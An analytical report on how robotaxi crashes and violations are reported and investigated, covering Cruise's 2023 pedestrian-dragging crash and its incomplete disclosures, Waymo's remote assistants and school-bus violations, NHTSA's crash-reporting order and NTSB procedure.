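The engineer played the video over his home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. During one showing, he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. A regulator asked whether remote assistants and the car's sensors could detect the trapped pedestrian. He said both could, although the software had failed to recognise her under the car. Either he or the regulator then remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but no one from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved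 with her underneath it.

Afterwards, a company lawyer told a colleague that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected NHTSA to ask about this once it had the full recording.

Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered showing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Two interviewees said that a colleague had been relieved that the DMV did not notice the dragging, and one of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

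When the video played properly for the city officials, they saw the car move and asked whether the woman was underneath. Cruise said yes. Viewers could therefore understand the video, but the dragging was easy to miss. It appeared in one of nine panes, seconds after shocking footage of a woman being hit by two cars. A Cruise vice president who showed the video to the mayor's office said that she had not noticed the dragging. Cruise was asking its regulators to spot an event that nobody had warned them about, which people supervising automation often fail to do.

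### Reports to NHTSA and statements to the press

NHTSA requires companies to report certain automated-driving crashes within a day and asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. The deputy general counsel and the communications director approved his draft, which omitted the dragging, hours after she had called it the biggest issue. Another lawyer, who had noticed that the video cut out, changed the description of the Nissan "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video.

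For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, especially on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered everything and reported no updates, and no lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the second movement in an updated report on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

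Cruise gave reporters worse information than it gave regulators. Shortly after midnight, before the communications team knew about the dragging, it drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after" hitting the woman. At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders, who by then knew about the dragging, discussed correcting Cruise's public statement and decided not to. One employee wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept giving reporters the false line that afternoon, along with a video that ended at the impact. *Forbes*, whose source was a local politician, published the first report of the dragging on 6 October.

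Cruise had reason to object to early coverage, which blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention it. But Cruise's response focused almost entirely on correcting that error, and the dragging undermined its message that a human driver was at fault. Cruise also wanted to expand, and the DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet. That day, engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

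### Suspension, penalties and closure

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA it is pausing driverless operations everywhere |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles to change the software |
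| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it is cutting 24 per cent of its workforce |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a $112,500 penalty; Cruise had offered $75,000 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA signs a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

Vogt resigned, and nine people left in December, including leaders of the legal and government affairs teams. The woman survived life-threatening injuries and reached a settlement, according to The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a news report that the settlement was worth more than $8 million.

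The three government penalties add up to about $2.1 million, far less than the settlement. The suspension did more damage because it ended Cruise's driverless service in its home city. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced Cruise to shut down operations. The DMV gave the omission and the car's behaviour as separate reasons for the suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid. GM attributed its withdrawal to the cost of expanding and to growing competition.

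NHTSA announced the largest of the three penalties on 30 September (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Its *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. While reviewing its earlier crash reports, Cruise found four others that needed more detail about the crash or what its system had done. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, but they suggest that incomplete reporting was not limited to a single crash. GM withdrew less than three months after NHTSA signed the order.

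Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations, which included putting one person in charge during a crisis and creating a small regulatory team reporting to the chief executive. It also created the post of chief safety officer. In the recall, Cruise said that its new software would have kept the car stationary after the October collision.

### No proof of intent, then an admission

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

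Part of the explanation is that the charge concerned the written report, while the law firm's best evidence of good faith came from the meetings. Staff could have honestly tried to play the video in the morning and still left the dragging out of the report that afternoon. Cruise's summary applies the finding only to the oral briefings. But Quinn Emanuel also examined the written reports and attributed the omission to weak oversight and lawyers who misunderstood the requirements, which conflicts with what Cruise later admitted.

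A finding that evidence "does not establish" intent does not rule it out. Someone can also intend to influence an investigation without expecting to conceal anything. For example, an employee who knew that NHTSA had the video might still have left out the dragging to keep attention on the Nissan.

The admission has limits as evidence too. It was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to agreed terms, in this case for three years. There was no trial, so no court tested the evidence, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement which employees had the intent. As in Tempe, only one party faced a criminal charge, but this car had no safety driver and the party charged was the company.

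Quinn Emanuel argued that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the video while hiding the dragging from the DMV. This is a good argument against an organised cover-up, but a much weaker one against the possibility that some employees preferred not to raise the subject. By the afternoon of 3 October, several employees knew that NHTSA had not seen the dragging in the meeting, and at least some suspected that the DMV had not seen it either. Whatever they had intended that morning, they now had reason to correct the record, but nobody called either agency to explain.

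The evidence that Cruise intended to mislead is clearest in its dealings with the press. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He credits Quinn Emanuel's report with compelling details but thinks its conclusion is too mild. He is right that the details support a stronger one. Senior leaders knew the car had moved again, discussed correcting the company's statement to the press and chose not to.

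### The limits of a review the company commissions

Smith also points out that Quinn Emanuel represented GM as well as Cruise. The firm quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but disclosed none of GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about the dealings between the two companies. Yet GM had pressed Cruise to correct its report to NHTSA. Readers cannot tell when GM's managers learned of the dragging, or whether they could have acted sooner.

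Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview any regulators. Cruise laid off staff during the review, and Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote assistants only after the layoffs. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also could not interview four of the contractors who had been at the scene. It considered the missing interviews inessential, but these people were among the most likely to know whom Cruise had told on the first night. Their absence weakens the firm's finding that, apart from the contractor's pictures, there was no conclusive evidence of any *employee* knowing about the dragging that night. Koopman adds that the remote assistants were contractors, so a statement about employees does not cover them.

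Both firms also left Cruise's wider safety practices out of their scope. Neither asked whether Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, as Koopman believes. A bystander called the emergency services, and neither firm asked why there is no sign that Cruise's staff did. Exponent's analysis is so heavily redacted that readers cannot see even how many cameras the car had.

Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the most favourable picture possible, because Cruise wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. That advice is sensible for the conclusions, but much of the evidence was plainly damaging to Cruise. Prosecutors counted the investigation's thoroughness and publication in the company's favour when they agreed not to take it to trial. A company in this position has good reason to let its lawyers collect embarrassing facts, but also to hope that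 they do not find intent.

A CPUC administrative law judge ordered Cruise to attach the report to its settlement proposal and to bring a witness with personal knowledge of it to a hearing in February 2024. This gave the CPUC, an outside body, the chance to question Cruise about its own review, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

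## Waymo, school buses and remote assistants, 2025 and 2026

By February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Like Cruise's cars, they have nobody in the driver's seat but can send questions to remote assistants. In the Cruise crash, the assistants connected too late to stop the car from setting off again. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, sent a question about it to an assistant and acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

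### How a car asks for help

Waymo describes the remote assistant's job most fully in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed with confidence. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant may only have to say whether a passenger has left the car dirty, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The assistant looks at what the car has transmitted, replies, and returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another car. This takes seconds on average.

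By Waymo's account, its software is the driver and remote assistants only advise it. The software keeps driving while it waits for an assistant's answer. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an answer arrives, and that it can reject advice. The closest assistants come to driving is using a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo had never used outside training. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the car "is always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks", The Blaze reported.

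This arrangement avoids the safety driver's main difficulty, which is watching for hours for a failure that rarely comes. But a remote assistant joins without having seen what led up to the problem. Assistants are also alerted only if the software detects its own uncertainty, so they would not hear about a car that was wrongly but confidently passing a school bus.

### About 70 assistants for 3,000 cars

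Peña acknowledged at the hearing that some assistants worked in the Philippines, but could not say how many. According to the letter later that month, about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country. A team that works only in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

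Applicants need a clean driving record for at least five years and must pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. They must then pass a certification test for each type of request. Waymo bans personal electronic devices from the room where they work, which is much easier to enforce in an office than in a test car. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) states that every assistant must hold a driver's licence. According to the letter, the overseas staff hold Philippine licences and Waymo trains them in local American road rules.

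*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares seven companies. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of them had no US licence. The report also criticises the longer communication delay with the Philippines, typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for the American centres. The extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant takes several seconds to answer a question about a parked bus, though it would matter to somebody steering a car remotely. The point about licences is stronger, since an assistant may have to judge what American traffic law requires.

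All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure because its software resolves most of them without help. It could instead publish the number of requests that people answer. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 assistants are enough.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. The cars sent so many requests at the same time that a backlog formed.

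The following example shows how a team that is normally large enough can fall behind. The number of assistants comes from Waymo, and the other figures are invented. Suppose 70 assistants support 2,000 cars on the road, each car needs an answer after every 60 minutes of driving, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. The cars send about 33 requests a minute, which keeps fewer than half of the assistants busy, so hardly any car has to wait.

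Suppose 800 of those cars are in a city that loses power, and each reaches a dark junction after every three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. If the assistants take requests in order, the average wait rises to 11 minutes. Each car in the city spends three minutes driving, 11 waiting and one getting its answer, so the 800 cars send about 53 requests a minute. The 1,200 cars elsewhere send another 17, which brings the total to the 70 a minute that the assistants can handle. At any moment, nearly 600 of the city's 800 cars are stopped in the queue.

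| Situation | Assistants | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 70 | Almost none |
| Power cut, cars ask at every dark junction | 70 | 11 minutes |
| Power cut, cars ask at every dark junction | 140 | About 2.6 minutes |
| Power cut, cars ask at one dark junction in ten | 70 | Almost none |

Stopping to request help is a cautious choice for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it at once can block traffic across a city. Waymo plans staffing from records of past requests by city and time of day, and those records would not reflect a rare event that affects every car at once. Doubling the staff helps in this example, but having the software request help less often helps more. That carries a risk, because the cars must then make more decisions correctly without help.

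### Austin, 12 January 2026

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, is extended. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened when a Waymo car encountered such a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

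At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was coming the other way, three lanes over from the bus, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The car sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none of them hit anyone.

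The software had correctly stopped and identified a possible school bus with its signals on, but it then abandoned that course of action on the remote assistant's advice. This is the reverse of the usual concern about automation bias, which is that a person will accept a machine's wrong recommendation.

The NTSB has not described what the assistant saw. The lights and stop arms were probably in view, since the car was facing the bus in daylight, but passing vehicles may have briefly blocked the cameras. The assistant might also have assumed the signals were off because other drivers kept going. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. A "no" could mean either that the vehicle did not look like a school bus or that its signals did not seem to be on.

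Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one did not, and Markey's staff cite the case as a reason to doubt Waymo's assurance. The software can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors detect, and the lane ahead was apparently clear. But whether the car could legally proceed depended on the bus's signals, which were the subject of its query to the remote assistant. If the software could not determine the answer itself, it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's.

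The remote assistant's wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could have required a second assistant to agree before the car moved, or had the car wait for the bus to leave whenever there was doubt.

Markey's report asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. Both explanations are less likely for an assistant in Michigan than for one in the Philippines. The NTSB's report states that the incident remains under investigation, but the trade magazine School Bus Fleet wrongly ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The magazine blamed the person nearest the system before anyone had finished examining the system, as a headline also did after Three Mile Island.

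The assistant gave a wrong answer and, unless the images were poor, bears some responsibility for it. But Waymo wrote the question, trained the assistant and decided that one reply was enough to send the car forward. Waymo also maintains that its software does the driving, which makes it hard for the company to attribute the violation to the assistant. On 3 December 2025, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how an assistant decides whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and how the company designs changes to the assistants' interface.

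### The fault that Waymo fixed

NHTSA's questions began with a case in Atlanta, where a local television station broadcast video in September 2025 of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left along its other side. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to CNA's *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA (2025) considered it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

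Waymo described the fault behind many of the school bus incidents in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A new software version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room. Making room is sensible when a bus is trying to move, but the software prioritized it over staying stopped for children.

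| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case of the fault, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in every affected car |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop service at bus times |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
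| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after an assistant's wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query on whether the fix worked |

Waymo finished installing the fix on every car eight weeks after the first known case, before it filed the recall. The filing therefore changed nothing on the road, but it put the cause and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to assess.

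### The school district's request

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them. By 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students got on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

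Within days, on 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped service at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesman said Waymo "refused to cease operations" during those hours and received its 20th citation on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

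Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated software already performed better than human drivers around school buses. If so, stopping service would have inconvenienced riders without protecting anyone. That position was reasonable in late November, when the fix had just gone in, but much weaker by late January, when the district had counted 23 incidents and again asked for a pause, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The pause would have covered a few hours on school days in one city.

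Waymo has since accepted a larger restriction. In a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo described events involving its cars around construction zones. A company committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026, after it had started updating the software. In Austin, by contrast, the company had kept driving when school buses were running, both while its engineers worked on the fault and after the fix, when violations continued.

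### Why violations continued

The January incident on East Oltorf Street had a different cause from the fault in the recall. The recalled software drove on because it calculated that it was blocking a bus. In January, an assistant had told the car that the signals were not active, so the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented the incident.

Other violations may not match the software fault either. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025, but Waymo did not release the faulty software until August. Waymo identified a real defect but defined it by its cause, whereas NHTSA's December letter covered any case of a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The broader definition matters because a child stepping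 off a bus faces the same danger whatever the cause.

The NTSB opened another inquiry after a further violation on 25 March 2026 (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). On 6 November NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, 2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It found that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

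The fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the fix. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so violations per mile could have fallen sharply while the total kept rising. But the recall was supposed to deal with the problem, and the cars kept breaking the same law after it.

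Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The NTSB may give a fuller explanation. Its report was still preliminary in September 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final one to take 12 to 24 months.

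### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less often than human drivers. It told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In December 2025 it told CBS News that its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes injuring pedestrians as human drivers did. Waymo's researchers have put earlier versions of this comparison through peer review.

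These figures are much better evidence than Tesla's, because Waymo's cars have no driver to take over when conditions get difficult, and the figures compare them with people driving in the same places. Peer review lets outside experts challenge the method, though the company still chooses which questions to study. If the figures are roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent many serious injuries, and taking the cars off the road entirely over the school-bus violations could do more harm than good.

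Crash rates cannot show how well the cars behave around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault, so those violations don't appear in its crash statistics, even though each one put a car where a child might have been crossing. A better measure would be violations per stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. NHTSA asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus. Publicly, Peña said only that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Blad. If that meant 2,000 a week, the cars would have 40,000 encounters in 20 weeks of school, and the 32 violations counted in Austin and Atlanta would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. The true rate would be higher if Peña's figure included moving buses or if some violations went unrecorded.

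Human drivers also break this law, as five other vehicles did on East Oltorf Street. But a low average is less reassuring for a fleet than for individual people, because a faulty software version puts the same fault in thousands of cars, while one person passing a school bus doesn't change how others drive. Waymo can also correct all its cars within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. Its safety record is therefore a good reason to let the service continue, but not to refuse a pause at bus times in one city.

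### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its Austin investigation, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

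Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). On 28 January Waymo also published its own account, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

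The comparison covers how quickly the car reacted, but not whether it should have been going more slowly. The car was travelling at 17 mph about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, while parents were dropping off their children. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough. The agency's first summary described the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later found from video that the SUV was in a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a clear warning that a child may step out.

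Waymo disclosed its crash to the regulator far more quickly and openly than Cruise did, but disclosure was also easier for Waymo. By its own account, its car had done better than a human driver would have, while Cruise would have had to volunteer that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

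## How self-driving crashes are reported, investigated and followed up

The same federal order required Cruise to report its San Francisco crash and Waymo to report its Santa Monica crash. Such a report may lead to an investigation by NHTSA or the NTSB, and the investigation may end in a recall or in recommendations for others to carry out.

### Reporting a crash

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because few manufacturers reported crashes to it promptly, and those few did so inconsistently. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators named in it, not to car owners or dealers. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts for three years from its issue in April 2025.

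A crash counts for reporting if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software switched itself off just before impact, as Autopilot often did.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
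| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

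Earlier versions of the order were stricter. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company had to file its first report within one day and another after ten days. Companies now update a report only when they receive new information, and they don't have to look for it. The 2025 amendment also ended duplicate reports by several companies about one crash, empty monthly reports, and reports of Level 2 crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, judged that the order had kept its basic structure but that some duties had become significantly easier.

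A five-day deadline may produce better first reports than a one-day deadline. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's report said he did not know about the dragging, and with more time he might have found out. But Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report, so lack of time does not fully explain the omission. The amended order has no fixed second deadline, which would at least force a company to look at its first report again.

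### What the crash data leave out

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but it does not collect the number of cars each company runs or the distance they travel, so the published data can make a safer company look worse. Suppose one company's cars crash 40 times in 20 million miles and another's crash 10 times in one million. The first company would show four times as many crashes, even though its rate is 2 per million miles and the second company's is 10.

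Crash counts for Level 2 cars are unreliable. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash learns of far more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Ford had no way to learn of the fatal BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, NTSB's summary of its work, last updated in April 2026. NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash.

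The order also covers only physical impacts, so it did not require Waymo to report when one of its cars drove past a school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them another way. In Atlanta and Austin, the evidence came from a television station and from cameras on the buses.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the self-driving system, whether the car was operating where its designers intended, and the written account of the crash. The public would expect to read in the written account that a car had moved off with somebody underneath it.

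### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, and its reasons for sending staff are not always about safety. *Fly By*, the Arnolt Center's investigation into the board's aviation work, found that board documents list likely media coverage as one consideration. Officials replied that they prioritize accidents likely to produce industry-wide recommendations.

Once investigators arrive, they set up a command post, usually in a hotel, and meet to form specialist groups and name the "parties" (NTSB, 2024). Parties are outside organisations that supply technical experts, and they often include the company whose product was involved. The groups meet every evening to compare progress. Each group later writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before the NTSB adds it to a public file called the docket. The NTSB may also hold a public hearing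 to gather facts.

NTSB staff then draft the full report, including the probable cause. Either an office director approves it or the board's members debate and adopt it in a public meeting, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The board adopted the Tempe report 20 months after the crash.

The party system gives the NTSB access to knowledge it could not keep on its own staff. Only Uber's engineers, for example, could readily explain why their software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. The risk is that a company with much to lose will steer the inquiry. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency limits this risk by excluding lawyers and insurers and keeping parties out of the analysis, though parties may submit proposed findings, which go into the docket. Party status is also a privilege that the NTSB can withdraw. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the Mountain View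 investigation for publishing information about the crash prematurely, although Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

These safeguards cannot reveal a fact that a company's experts know but nobody thinks to ask about. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of aviation investigations, recommended strengthening the party process. It also recommended a fuller statement of causation, which would have suited the Tempe crash.

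### Blame and honest error

Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and a statute bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Investigators' factual reports are exempt, so a plaintiff can use the speeds and timings in them but not the board's view of the cause.

These rules exist partly because investigators need people to describe their own mistakes. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, argued for a "just culture" in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An organisation with a just culture protects people who make honest errors, so that they will report them, but still disciplines people who act recklessly. Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual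 will not prevent the error from happening again.

Waymo could apply this test to the assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin. It could show other assistants the same images and question without saying why it was asking. If many also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly in the images or the wording.

The test is harder to apply to Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road, and she started playing a television show before the drive, which most people would call reckless. But Uber seldom checked whether drivers followed its phone rule, and it had still caught 18 others breaking it. If many careful people break a rule, their employer has probably let that become normal.

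Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between error and recklessness rather than discover it. They usually draw it after the harm is known, so he thought it mattered most who had the power to do so. At Uber, managers had that power, and they dismissed some of the drivers they caught and retrained others. They may have had good reasons for treating drivers differently, but a driver deciding whether to admit a lapse could not have predicted whether she would be dismissed or retrained.

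Kroll and colleagues also presume that the people running a system acted in good faith on the information they had. The danger is that managers will claim this protection too. A review that blames "the system" may name nobody, not even the people who designed it, which is why Thompson objected to the commission on the September 11 attacks.

Defenders of just culture can reply that it protects a person's report of an error, not a company's decisions about staffing or testing, and that courts and regulators can still judge those decisions. This reply works when a court or regulator does judge them. After the Tempe crash, the Yavapai County prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company.

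American law also protects the wrong side, because it bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages, where the defendant is often a company, but not in criminal trials, where the defendant after the Tempe crash was the driver. A safety driver should therefore ask a lawyer before talking to the NTSB, even though the agency says it does not assign blame.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Under the Act, their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises and demand information, so they won't have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. In 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet.

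### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

The NTSB records what each recipient does about its recommendations. More than six years after the Tempe report, four of its six recommendations were still open.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable response |
| Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor safety drivers | NHTSA | Open, unacceptable response |
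| Make companies apply to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattention | Arizona | Open, awaiting response |
| Have experts judge each application before granting a permit | Arizona | Open, awaiting response |
| Tell all the states about the crash and encourage them to take both of the steps proposed to Arizona | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Closed |
| Complete a safety management system | Uber | Closed |

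In a letter of 6 March 2020, NHTSA (2020) declined to make self-assessments compulsory. It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate them, and that a voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to rate its response as acceptable.

NHTSA's argument is a reasonable objection to grading the assessments but a weak one to collecting them. Its guidance already listed 12 subjects for an assessment to cover, so it could have required manufacturers to address each one and published their answers. Under the voluntary system, 16 manufacturers had submitted assessments by November 2019, and an NTSB investigator said some "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). The NTSB again argued for compulsory risk management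 in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), also without success.

Federal law gives the US transport secretary 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing, and NHTSA replied within 86 days. States have no such duty, which may be why the Arizona entries still show the board waiting for a reply.

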